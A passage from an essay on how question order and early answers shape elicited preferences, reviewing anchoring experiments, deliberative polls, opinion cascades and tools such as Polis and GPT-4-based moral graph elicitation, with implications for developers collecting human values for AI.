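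The researchers' explanation is that people have only a rough range of acceptable prices. Someone might think that an ordinary bottle is worth between $5 and $30 and a rare one between $10 and $50. A price of $25 is inside both ranges, so she could reasonably say yes or no to either bottle. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary bottle, she must also value the rare one at more than $25 to stay consistent. Her later answers fit together, but they depend on an arbitrary first answer.

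The students may not have known what the products cost in shops. The next experiments therefore used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price, and everyone heard it before valuing it. The researchers split 132 people at MIT into three groups. They asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked another about 50 cents, and gave the third no figure. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise, three times for each length. A computer drew a payment at random, and participants heard the noise and got the money only if the draw was above their price, so their best strategy was to name the lowest payment they would really accept.

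The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 and the third group for 44. All three groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The amounts the groups asked for did not converge over nine rounds with real noise and real money.

A third experiment, with 90 students, used longer noises and higher payments, and also reversed the order of the questions.

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest noise first | Average price, longest noise first |
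|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The people who started with the shortest noise asked for about 50% more in total for the same three noises than the other group. The two groups' first prices were fairly close ($3.78 and $5.16), although one group's first noise lasted six times as long as the other's. Each group then adjusted its prices in the sensible direction from there. As in the trolley experiments, nobody could change an earlier answer, so this result alone doesn't establish path dependence.

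The fifth experiment comes closer. Its 44 participants heard three different noises, each with a hypothetical offer. One group got offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the other got the same offers in reverse. When they priced the third noise, both groups had considered all three offers, but the group that began with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 in the other group. The gap had been 39 cents after the first offer and 20 after the second, so about half of the initial effect wore off quickly and most of the rest remained at the end. This is primacy, whereas the belief-adjustment model predicts recency when people make a judgment after every item.

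An auction did not remove the effect either. People in groups of six to eight first considered a payment of either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid for the chance to be paid for listening. Bids converged within groups but not between the two conditions, and the average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent condition and 59 cents in the dollar condition. Everyone in a group had started from the same figure, so learning what the others would accept could not correct its influence.

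The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Zacharias Maniadis and two colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect.

### Why consistent answers can mislead

Suppose that someone's price for $t$ seconds of noise is

$$P(t) = a \cdot g(t),$$

where $g(t)$ describes how the price rises with the length of the noise, and $a$ is a multiplier that the first question influences. A researcher can check whether the person asks for more money for more noise, and whether two minutes costs the same multiple of one minute each time. These checks test $g$. The person passes or fails them whatever the value of $a$. In the second experiment, the ratios between the prices for different lengths were about the same in all three groups, even though the prices themselves were not.

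The same problem affects tests of whether someone's choices contradict one another, because choices can follow an orderly pattern without orderly preferences behind them. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembered every earlier choice and insisted on being consistent would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if the first choice had been arbitrary. They also cite the economist Gary Becker, who observed in 1962 that shoppers who spent their money at random would still buy less of a product when its price rose.

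An interviewer could make this mistake with Ines. Suppose the first question is whether a patient with a child should go ahead of a childless patient who has waited one year longer. She says yes, and from then on she treats having a child as worth a bit more than a year of waiting. If the question had mentioned five years, she might also have said yes, and then treated having a child as worth more than five years. Neither interview would contain a contradiction, so to discover the problem, the interviewer would have to randomly assign people different opening questions and compare the results.

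Some comparisons stayed much the same despite the manipulation. After the third experiment, participants ranked the noise among ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and neither the first figure nor the order of the noises affected its rank. After the fifth, 72% of one group and 64% of the other preferred the noise to having a finger in a vise, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The first figure and the order may therefore matter less to a developer who only needs to know which of two things people like better.

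Moral questions often require an exchange rate, though, as when a rule trades dependants against waiting time. In the sixth experiment, the first question changed people's exchange rates even though no money was involved. People chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would endure up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose first question mentioned three minutes. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

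### Surveys that put a price on public goods

Economists use surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake. According to Ariely and colleagues, two studies from the 1990s found the same starting-point effect in these surveys. People who first answered a yes-or-no question about a higher amount then said they would pay more.

These surveys also show that a sequence of questions can make people appear sensitive to scale. In one study, people offered about as much to clean up a single polluted lake in Ontario as other people offered to clean up all the polluted lakes there. Answers depend much more on scale when the same person values several quantities. In a study of groceries, the difference between what people would pay for a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as great when each person valued both as when each valued only one. Someone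 who has just put a price on cleaning up one lake knows that the price for all the lakes should be higher. Their second answer is therefore more consistent with the first, but the first may still have been a guess.

The evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. In *Learning Design Contingent Valuation*, Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008) used repeated valuations in a survey to test the rival views. They rejected both coherent arbitrariness and the idea that people have well-formed values from the start. With repetition, the influence of the starting figure faded and answers moved towards what standard economic theory predicts. Discovered preferences would produce this pattern, which conflicts with the nine rounds of noise, where the gap persisted. But convergence does not prove discovery, because a series of similar questions could also teach everyone the same way of thinking about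 lakes, and they would then converge on values the survey had helped to create.

### The same kidney choices over two weeks

When questioning lasts for days, people may also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the first question. Keswani and colleagues, whose kidney study supplied the earlier baseline of 6 to 20% changed answers, tried to separate noise from real change. Participants completed up to five sessions of about 22 minutes each, roughly two days apart.

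Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and expected years of life gained. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session to estimate how much each feature mattered to that person. They then used the models from different sessions to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how far the agreement between predictions exceeded chance.

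If Ines sometimes presses the wrong button but always weighs patients the same way, her answers to repeated questions will vary while her models agree. If she changes her mind about what matters, the models should disagree. Across participants, agreement between models was lower when sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split participants into four groups at the median of each measure.

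| | Models agree across sessions | Models disagree across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers to repeated questions | 147 people, who relied more and more on their most important feature | 49 people, who did the same but started with more features in play |
| Changing answers to repeated questions | 55 people, who used many features throughout | 153 people, who used many features and kept changing their weights |

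The method only partly separates noise from changes in values. A model fitted to 60 erratic choices will itself be erratic, so a careless person could end up among the 153 without having changed any values. The two measures are strongly correlated (0.65), as one would expect if noise affected both. The paper also reports that the weights of these 153 people shifted more and more over the sessions, but its measure is cumulative and can only rise. The fact that their total was higher than the other groups' is more informative.

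Even a clear trend can have two explanations. People who came to rely on one feature may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore their later answers in the first case and prefer them in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the two explanations can't be told apart from choices alone, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

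The stability of people's choices matters for any system trained on them. The researchers trained a separate model of the same type on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the least stable group than for the 147 in the most stable one. For the least stable group, predictions also got clearly worse over time in three of four tests.

The study did not compare different orders of questions. But if people simplify their decisions over time, they will judge the same question more simply in the fifth session than in the first. A developer who always leaves a topic until last will then learn a simplified version of people's views on it.

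### When one answer selects the next question

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the questions without looking at previous answers. An adaptive procedure uses each answer to decide what to ask next. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested one on the pandemic question of which patients should get a critical care bed when there aren't enough. They simulated 25 policies using British data and described each by its outcomes, such as total years of life saved and the chance of survival in each of six age groups.

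The procedure assumes that a person gives each outcome some weight. If $x$ is the list of a policy's outcomes and $u$ is the list of weights, the person's score for the policy is $u \cdot x$. The questioning then works as follows:

1. At the start, every list of non-negative weights that add up to 1 is possible.
2. The person sees two policies and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
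3. The software removes the weights that don't fit the answers so far, with some allowance for mistakes.
4. It selects the next pair of policies, and the process repeats until the person has answered ten questions.

For step 4, the software solves

$$\max_{\text{question}} \; \min_{\text{answer}} \; \max_{x} \; \min_{u} \; u \cdot x.$$

For each question it could ask, the method assumes that the person gives the least helpful answer. It finds the policy it would recommend after that answer, and scores this policy using whichever remaining weights give it the lowest score. It then asks the question that leads to the highest score. Johnston and colleagues worked out the next question in advance for all 29,523 sequences of up to nine answers, so participants never had to wait.

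If the same ten questions get the same ten answers, step 3 leaves the same set of weights whatever order the questions come in. Order still matters because early answers determine which questions come later, and because people may answer a question differently depending on what came before it.

The risk is easy to see in a simpler procedure that makes no allowance for mistakes. Suppose the procedure estimates how much weight Ines gives to saving years of life, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to equal access. Her true weight is 0.6. Each answer places her weight above or below a threshold, which is always the midpoint of the remaining range.

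| | First question | Second | Third | Fourth | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | Above 0.5 | Below 0.75 | Below 0.625 | Above 0.5625 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| First answer wrong | Below 0.5 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.375 | Above 0.4375 | 0.4375 to 0.5 |

In the second row, Ines answers the last three questions truthfully, and her four answers are consistent with each other. The procedure still gets her weight wrong, because after the first answer it never asks about weights above 0.5. Allowing for mistakes would keep higher weights possible, but the later questions would still tend to come from the wrong part of the range. If she tries to be consistent with her first answer, even a question about higher weights might not reveal the error.

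Johnston and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 193 of them. Each person answered a block of ten adaptive questions and a block of ten random ones. The adaptive block came first for 94 people and the random block for 99. Between the blocks, everyone answered three unrelated puzzles, to reduce any carry-over. Finally, each person compared the policy recommended from their answers to the adaptive block with the one recommended from their answers to the random block.

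Among the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the adaptive recommendation and 61 the random one. The order of the blocks did not detectably change this result (p = 0.43). This is only weak evidence that order had no effect, because with fewer than 100 people in each order, the test would have missed a 15-percentage-point difference about half the time.

It also tested only whether order changed how often people preferred the adaptive recommendation, not whether order changed what the procedure learned. Suppose starting with the random block led people to favour younger patients throughout. The recommendations from both blocks might then favour the young, and people might still prefer the adaptive one just as often. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare the recommended policies or the estimated weights between the two orders.

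The experiment also did not vary the first question of the adaptive block, because the software had no answers to base it on yet. After that, people's paths separated quickly, and 128 of the 193 gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave. An experiment could choose the first question at random from several equally informative ones and then compare the recommendations.

### Where people stand and how much it matters to them

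If the order of considerations changes someone's answer, their position could have changed, or the issue could have become more important to them. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2026) describes a survey method designed to measure the two separately. Just after the European elections of June 2024, 469 people in France rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that policies should support disadvantaged groups, and that policies should support groups that contribute to the economy.

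After answering freely, participants answered again in 19 rounds with restrictions. In some rounds, moving one slider up forced the other down. People who couldn't give their ideal answer to both questions had to decide which to compromise on. From these compromises, Seror estimated each person's ideal answers and the relative importance they gave each question.

When the question about disadvantaged groups came first, its share of importance was about 0.08 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated ideal answer to the other question was about 0.28 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, while the ideal answer to the question about disadvantaged groups did not clearly change. As a fraction of its scale, the effect on importance was roughly three times the larger effect on an ideal answer, and it was the only effect clearly distinguishable from chance.

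A shift of 0.08 is small, but it can reverse which of the two principles someone compromises more. Suppose they have to give up four points in total across the two answers. Under the model Seror used, with a share of 0.46 for the first question, they would give up 2.16 points on that question and 1.84 on the other. With a share of 0.54, the two numbers swap. Developers face this problem when they have to turn a list of principles that most people accept into a rule for cases where the principles conflict.

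The importance shares depend on the formula that Seror fitted, and two questions in one country can't show how general the pattern is. The software bases the restrictions in the 19 rounds on each person's first, unrestricted answers, and Seror acknowledges that any bias in those answers carries over into the later rounds. On average, about 15 of a person's 19 answers were consistent with a single ideal point, but this is another test of consistency and can't show whether the ideal point existed before the survey.

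### Letting a language model conduct the interview

In the procedures so far, people can answer only with numbers or choices. Moral graph elicitation, a method from Klingefjord and colleagues, starts with interviews in which people explain themselves to a chatbot in their own words. GPT-4 writes the values cards, which list what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. It also writes the stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's.

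One value counts as wiser than another if it clarifies what was important about the other, or balances it with something else that matters. When a majority of participants agree that the person in a story became wiser, the software draws an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, for that type of situation. It then ranks the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values. The graph in this trial had 85 values and 100 arrows.

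Order could affect the result at several points.

| Step | How order could matter | Did the trial compare alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | The opening question may determine which part of their life people talk about | No, although follow-up questions differed between people |
| Values card | GPT-4's first draft may limit what people think of adding | No, although people could edit the card until they were satisfied |
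| Story | Each story goes from one value to the other, in a direction that GPT-4 chooses | No reported test of the same pair in reverse |
| Time of arrival | Early participants have fewer existing values to react to | No |
| Ranking | It can't, because the same votes give the same ranking in any order | Not needed |

The direction of the stories seems the most serious of these. GPT-4 writes each story so that the change looks like a plausible gain in wisdom. A reader who agrees that someone became wiser by moving from "follow tradition" to "make an informed choice" might also have agreed with an equally well-written story about the opposite change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that this needs more work. A direct test would show each version to half of the participants. If majorities approved of both, the arrow would reflect the storytelling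 more than the values.

The finished graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers take as a sign that it is coherent. But the graph could also be coherent because GPT-4 consistently treated some values as wiser than others and wrote persuasive stories to match. In that case, the order of the values would come from the model, even though the participants cast the votes.

Time of arrival had a direct effect in one extra part of the study, where participants chose which values from a wider selection would be wise to apply. The software shortlisted the 12 newest values and the 12 that people had chosen most often when they saw them, then showed each participant the six closest in theme to their own. A value that happened to be popular with its first few viewers would therefore get more chances to be chosen.

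About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. These figures matter for whether people will accept the outcome, but each person went through only one version of the interview, so the figures can't show whether that person would have been just as happy with a different card.

More recent trials of AI interviewers have the same limitation. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews that its model Claude conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, and reported whether participants were satisfied and felt the conversation had captured their thoughts. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment in 2025 in which about 70,000 job applicants could get an AI or a human interviewer. They compared how the two types of interviewer affected job offers and how long people stayed in the job, but did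 not compare question orders.

An AI interviewer would make it cheap to test order directly. It could ask a random half of participants about patients' children first and the other half about the waiting list first, cover both topics with everyone, and record each person's view at the end. Because a chatbot's follow-up questions vary by chance, some participants would also need two interviews with the same opening, to show how often results differ even when the opening doesn't change.

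## Studies of deliberating groups

In 2002, political scientists ran a test of this kind with groups of citizens instead of single interviewees. Every group discussed the same two local issues in a randomly assigned order, and the researchers recorded opinions halfway through and at the end. Groups complicate the test in a way interviews don't, because the participants raise many of the considerations themselves.

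### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary poll records what people think now. A deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, tries to find out what they would think if they knew more and had considered the issue for longer. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, describes the usual steps:

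1. Researchers interview a random sample of the public about one or more issues.
2. They invite the same people to a weekend of discussion and send them balanced briefing materials.
3. At the event, they randomly assign the participants to small groups with trained moderators.
4. Each group discusses an issue and agrees on questions, which a panel of competing experts and politicians then answers in front of everybody.
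5. At the end, the participants answer the original questions again.

Nearly every step of a group deliberation involves some choice of order. The organizers decide which issue comes first and how to arrange the arguments in the briefing materials. Somebody in each group has to speak first, and the panel answers one question before another. The final questionnaire measures the combined effect of these steps, so a difference between two groups' answers doesn't show which step produced it.

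### The New Haven experiment

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports the 2002 poll, which took place in and around New Haven, Connecticut. One issue was whether the local airport should expand its passenger service, keep it as it was or end it. The other was whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses. The options were for towns to keep all of this revenue, share it by voluntary agreement with their neighbours, share it in return for state incentives, or be required by the state to share it.

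The researchers interviewed 1,032 people, 133 of whom came to the weekend event. They divided the participants into 16 small groups and randomly chose eight to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight discussed the issues in the reverse order. On Sunday morning, everyone discussed both issues again. The analysis covers 64 people who began with the airport and 68 who began with revenue sharing. Participants gave their opinions by telephone before the event, then on paper after the first session and at the end of the weekend.

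Farrar and colleagues varied the order mainly to isolate the effect of the discussions. People who agree to attend a deliberative poll may read the briefing materials, follow the news more closely and talk to their families, so their opinions can change before they arrive. By Saturday lunchtime, both halves had done all of that and spent a morning in moderated discussion, and they differed only in which issue they had discussed. If those who had discussed revenue sharing now viewed it differently from those who had not, the discussion was probably the reason. Medical researchers use waiting lists in the same way when they want a comparison group but also want every patient to be treated eventually.

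The researchers combined people's ratings of the options into scores from −1 to 1. "Optional sharing" here covers both voluntary agreements and state incentives.

| What a higher score favours | Issue discussed first | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding airport service over ending it | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| | Revenue sharing | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Optional sharing over local control | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
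| | Revenue sharing | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Optional sharing over compulsory sharing | Airport | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| | Revenue sharing | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The clearest effect is in the comparison between optional sharing and local control. People who discussed revenue sharing in the morning moved 0.31 points towards optional sharing, while the others hardly moved. The others moved 0.32 points when they discussed it in the afternoon and on Sunday. On the airport, both halves had become less keen on expansion by Saturday lunchtime, and the difference between their changes could easily be due to chance.

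Farrar and colleagues also measured how close people's rankings came to being single-peaked, the condition that prevents cycles in majority votes. Their score is the largest share of participants whose rankings are all single-peaked when the options are arranged along the same line. If four out of five people's rankings fit the line and the fifth person ranks both ends above the middle, the score is 0.8. On revenue sharing, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.78 among those who discussed the issue in the morning, and from 0.56 to 0.63 among the others. After the second half of the weekend, the scores were 0.76 and 0.84. On the airport, both groups started at 0.80 or above and ended at 0.84 and 0.86.

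Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion matters more on unfamiliar issues. In the year before their poll, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. If Farrar and colleagues are right, a developer who asks people about unfamiliar questions, such as how an AI system should behave, should expect a large difference between the answers of people who have discussed a question and those who haven't yet.

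### Whether the two halves still differed at the end

Farrar and colleagues give each half's final scores but don't test whether they differ. On optional sharing against local control, the halves were 0.25 points apart at lunchtime on Saturday and 0.02 apart at the end, as in the version of Ines's interview in which the difference fades. The policy recommendations also converged. Halfway through, a voluntary agreement would have beaten every other option in a pairwise vote only among people who had already discussed revenue sharing, while the others still favoured state incentives. At the end, it would have done so in both halves.

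The other gaps did not close. On optional versus compulsory sharing, the halves were 0.03 points apart halfway and 0.09 apart at the end. On the airport, they were 0.16 apart halfway and 0.19 apart at the end, but they had already been 0.08 apart before discussion began. Comparing how far each half moved over the whole weekend allows for such initial differences. The movements differed by 0.11 on the airport, 0.10 on local control and 0.08 on compulsory sharing. Each difference is only 1.0 to 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

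That is weak evidence against path dependence, because the sample was small. For the airport, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, and the true uncertainty is greater because people in the same small group influence one another. The whole poll moved average opinion on the airport by 0.11, so an order effect that large could have gone unnoticed.

Order may also have affected how much people learned. On two quiz questions about revenue sharing, asked at the end, people who had discussed the issue first got 67% of the answers right, and people who had discussed it second got 52%. On two questions about the airport, the corresponding figures were 56% and 52%. Perhaps participants were fresher in the morning. Two questions per issue are too few to be sure, but fatigue would give organizers a reason to vary the schedule even if opinions converged.

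The experiment is a weak test of order because its two issues have little to do with each other. There is no obvious reason why hearing about the airport first should change someone's view on tax revenue. In Ines's case, however, the patient's children and the waiting list both bear on a single question. A closer test would give every group the same arguments about one issue, but half the groups would hear the case for sharing tax revenue first and the other half would hear the case against it first. It would also omit Sunday's joint session or measure opinions before it, because returning to both issues may have removed differences that existed on Saturday night.

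### Whether groups with the same materials reach the same conclusions

A deliberative poll usually has a dozen or more small groups, all with the same briefing materials and the same experts. If the route a discussion takes doesn't matter, these groups should end with more similar views than if it does. Luskin, Sood and colleagues asked a slightly different question in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), for which they collected data on 372 small groups from 21 deliberative polls. They asked whether social pressure regularly pushes groups in one of three directions. Members might become more alike (homogenization), the group's average might move towards the nearer extreme (polarization), or the average might move towards the initial views of men, or of richer or better-educated members (domination).

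Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, there was very little convergence among members, movement towards the nearer extreme, or movement towards the views of the advantaged. Members became more alike in 60% of cases, but the average reduction in spread was tiny. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases and towards the views of the advantaged in 45 to 48%, depending on the kind of advantage. People did change their minds, with the average participant moving by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average net change was 0.09.

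These results are reassuring about systematic social pressure, but they don't show whether the groups agreed with each other. Suppose two groups both start at 0.6, and one moves to 0.7 while the other moves to 0.5. The first has moved towards the nearer extreme and the second away from it, so the average polarization is zero, yet the groups end 0.2 apart. Testing for divergence would require checking whether the groups' averages on each issue vary more at the end than at the start.

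Luskin and colleagues think the design of deliberative polls helps them avoid these distortions. The organizers don't ask for a joint decision and strongly discourage shows of hands and statements such as "I prefer policy X" during the discussion. Participants are supposed to talk about reasons and then answer a questionnaire anonymously. These rules should also weaken the effect of speaking order, because a person who speaks sixth has heard five sets of reasons but may not know how the first five would vote. A citizens' assembly that has to agree on recommendations can't keep its members' positions as private.

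### More mixing, for more than one possible reason

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured whether people's opinions keep the same order relative to one another, which averages and spreads don't show. If everybody becomes one point more favourable to a policy, the average rises but the order stays the same. The average may not change if some supporters become sceptics and some sceptics become supporters, but people have traded places, which Goyal and colleagues call opinion mixing.

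They studied two online deliberative polls held with the company Meta, one in 2022 on the metaverse and one in 2023 on generative AI. The first had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and the second had 1,529. Each also had a control group that answered both surveys without reading the materials or joining a discussion. The measure of mixing is a rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, which considers every possible pair of people:

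$$\tau = \text{share of pairs that keep their order} - \text{share of pairs that swap}.$$

On the median question in 2022, $\tau$ was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 among controls, so about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% without it. In 2023, the shares were 66% and 69%. The effect is small but consistent, appearing on 97% of questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. Roughly a third of the controls' pairs also swapped places, although the controls had discussed nothing. Some controls may have reconsidered on their own, but much of the swapping is presumably the same noise that makes people change their answers to repeated kidney questions.

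Deliberation also made the spread of opinion less predictable. In 2022, disagreement increased on 28 of 71 questions among participants but on only 2 among controls.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra mixing may be a sign of people engaging with the arguments instead of going along with the group. It could also come from rooms moving in different directions. If one room moves up two points and another moves down two, many people will swap ranks with someone in the other room, even if nobody swaps ranks with anyone in their own. Researchers could separate these explanations by calculating $\tau$ within rooms and between rooms. If most of the extra mixing were between rooms, it would look less like individual reconsideration and more like an effect of which discussion people happened to join.

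A third poll, held at American colleges in 2021, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Goyal and colleagues used language models to rate 6,232 statements from 116 rooms. When the average statement about a proposal was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, the room's opinion shifted 1.6 points further in favour on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants who had said nothing about the proposal shifted 1.2 points further. The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions better, but new arguments made no measurable difference.

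What people say in a discussion may therefore affect the group's final views, but the study can't establish this, because someone who changed their mind while reading the briefing materials would both speak and vote differently. The analysis also averages the statements in each discussion, so it doesn't distinguish groups where supporters spoke early from groups where they spoke late. The platform gives people turns of up to 45 seconds from a visible queue, so researchers should be able to use its records to check whether early statements predict the outcome better than late ones.

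### Why divergence doesn't prove path dependence

Suppose researchers did find that rooms with the same materials end far apart. The order in which people spoke could explain it, but so could the people. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* describes a standard way to model the influence of a group's members. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization*, a person's opinion after the discussion depends on their own earlier opinion and on the average earlier opinion of the others at the table:

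$$\text{opinion after} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{own opinion before} + b_2 \times \text{others' average before} + \text{other factors}.$$

If $b_2$ is positive, people at a table that happens to contain more supporters will move towards support, whoever speaks first. Random assignment makes tables similar on average, but any two can differ quite a lot. The groups that Luskin and colleagues studied had about 15 members. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, two random groups of 15 will start about 0.07 apart on average, which is almost as large as the typical net change from a weekend of deliberation.

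Groups also differ in their moderators and in chance events, and no group can hold its first discussion twice. But with enough groups, researchers could randomly choose the opening speaker in each, then compare groups where a supporter spoke first with groups where an opponent did.

### Parallel worlds

An online experiment can get closer to rerunning history. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) divided 2,271 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, into ten "worlds" of about 230 people. Participants took turns saying whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, including a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. In the other two worlds, every statement was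 purple, so participants didn't know what anyone else thought.

The colours more than doubled the gap between the parties and made it much harder to predict which side each party would take. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree changed from one world to another. In one world, for example, most Democrats endorsed a statement about student character and most Republicans rejected it, while in four others the parties took the opposite sides.

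The early participants seem to explain much of this. Across issues and worlds, the gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gaps in the worlds with colours had a correlation of only 0.18 with those in the purple worlds. The first ten answers in a world therefore predicted its later gap better than the answers people gave alone in the purple worlds.

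A simplified model shows why a few early answers can matter so much. Suppose each newcomer sees only which answer is ahead in their own party and gives that answer 62% of the time, which is how often people in the worlds with colours sided with their party. If an answer is $k$ votes ahead, the probability that it ever loses its lead is

$$\left(\frac{0.38}{0.62}\right)^k.$$

A one-vote lead disappears 61% of the time, compared with 9% for a five-vote lead. The first answer to get ahead does so largely by chance, but its lead is then self-reinforcing. Macy and colleagues found no sign that the worlds were converging as more people answered, although they can't rule out eventual convergence.

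The researchers chose colours as the signal partly to prevent convergence. In an earlier experiment with music charts, people saw how popular each song was, and every unexpected choice changed the numbers a little for the next person, which gradually corrected early accidents. Colours show only who is ahead, so a single unexpected answer usually doesn't change them. The researchers also chose unfamiliar issues, testing the statements beforehand and selecting ones on which the parties had little existing disagreement. The results therefore apply more to new questions than to abortion or gun control.

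People in a moderated discussion receive very different signals from those in the experiment. Participants in the experiment saw a colour but no arguments and couldn't reply to anyone, and the question began by reminding them which party they belonged to. They also answered each question only once, so the first ten people never learned what the next 200 thought. In a deliberative poll, everyone hears reasons from several sides and gives a final answer after the discussion.

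A second experiment suggests that attention to content weakens cascades. Before giving their own opinions, 2,310 people had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree. Early participants' opinions were now a weaker predictor of later opinion (0.42) than opinions in the worlds without colours (0.69). Macy and colleagues think that the extra tasks drew attention to the issue itself. Deliberation should draw attention to it more thoroughly.

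But discussion also adds pressures that were absent when people saw only colours. Macy and colleagues expect that influence would have been much stronger in a chat room, where people can show approval or hostility. So it is hard to say whether speaking order matters more or less in a real group than the colours did in this experiment. The rule against announcing positions probably helps, since a position is the part of a contribution most like a colour.

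### Polis, where early votes affect what later people see

Anthropic used the platform Polis to collect rules for its chatbot. Polis participants see one short statement at a time and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass", or add their own. The software then sorts people into groups that vote alike and reports where the groups agree. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with more than 6.5 million votes.

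The organizer writes the first statements, typically about 23, so early participants react to the organizer's view of the topic. Later participants may see statements that did not exist when the early ones voted, and only about 8.5% of people return for a second session. In conversations where organizers let the list of statements grow, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements. Two people in the same conversation can therefore see mostly different considerations, depending on when they arrive and what the software shows them.

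The software usually chooses the next statement by a weighted lottery. Let $S$ be the number of votes a statement has received, $a$ a smoothed share of "agree" votes, $p$ a smoothed share of passes, and $E$ a measure of how strongly the statement separates the groups. Its weight is

$$\left[(1-p)(E+1)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of agree votes plus one, divided by $S+2$, and $p$ is the same calculation for passes. The last factor gives new statements a better chance. Imagine a statement with three votes, ignoring the "agree" that Polis automatically records for its author.

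| The three votes | $a$ | $p$ | Weight compared with three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 4/5 | 1/5 | 256 times |
| All disagree | 1/5 | 1/5 | 16 times |
| All pass | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 |

With the same $E$, a statement that its first three readers agree with is far more likely to be shown to a fourth than one that the first three pass on. The formula only counts votes, so their order doesn't affect the weight. But if the first few people pass and the software stops showing the statement, it may never get the votes that would have raised its weight. An unpopular statement is also less likely to be shown, even if it describes a real disagreement. After ten votes, unanimous agreement gives a statement 121 times the weight that unanimous disagreement does.

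Because of a programming error, Polis ignored the weights between March 2025 and July 2026 and gave every statement the same chance. Gelauff points out that researchers could compare conversations from that period with others, if they can establish which version of the software each one used. The comparison could show whether the weighted lottery favours statements that please early voters, though it would not be a randomized experiment, since topics and organizers also changed.

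Order can also affect the final report. Polis recalculates the opinion groups while votes are still coming in, and each calculation starts from the result of the previous one. Gelauff recalculated the groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone. The number of groups matched the number Polis had reported in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine.

This appears to be the closest anyone has come to rerunning a Polis conversation in another order, and it tests only the last step. The votes stayed the same, so it doesn't show how people would have voted if they had seen other statements first. It also doesn't show what would happen if the same votes arrived in a different sequence, because Gelauff removed the history instead of rearranging it. Some of the mismatches may have other causes, since the exported data omit the intermediate calculations and Gelauff found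 several bugs in the code. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new groupings are better than the official ones. Still, a headline such as "the public is split into two camps" may partly depend on when people voted, and an organizer can avoid that by recalculating the groups once voting has closed.

### The Habermas Machine, where the first draft sets the topic

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses language models to write a statement a whole group can support. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) introduce it with the example of the American rules for allocating kidneys, which took 20 years of public consultation to revise. A round with the machine takes about 15 minutes per question.

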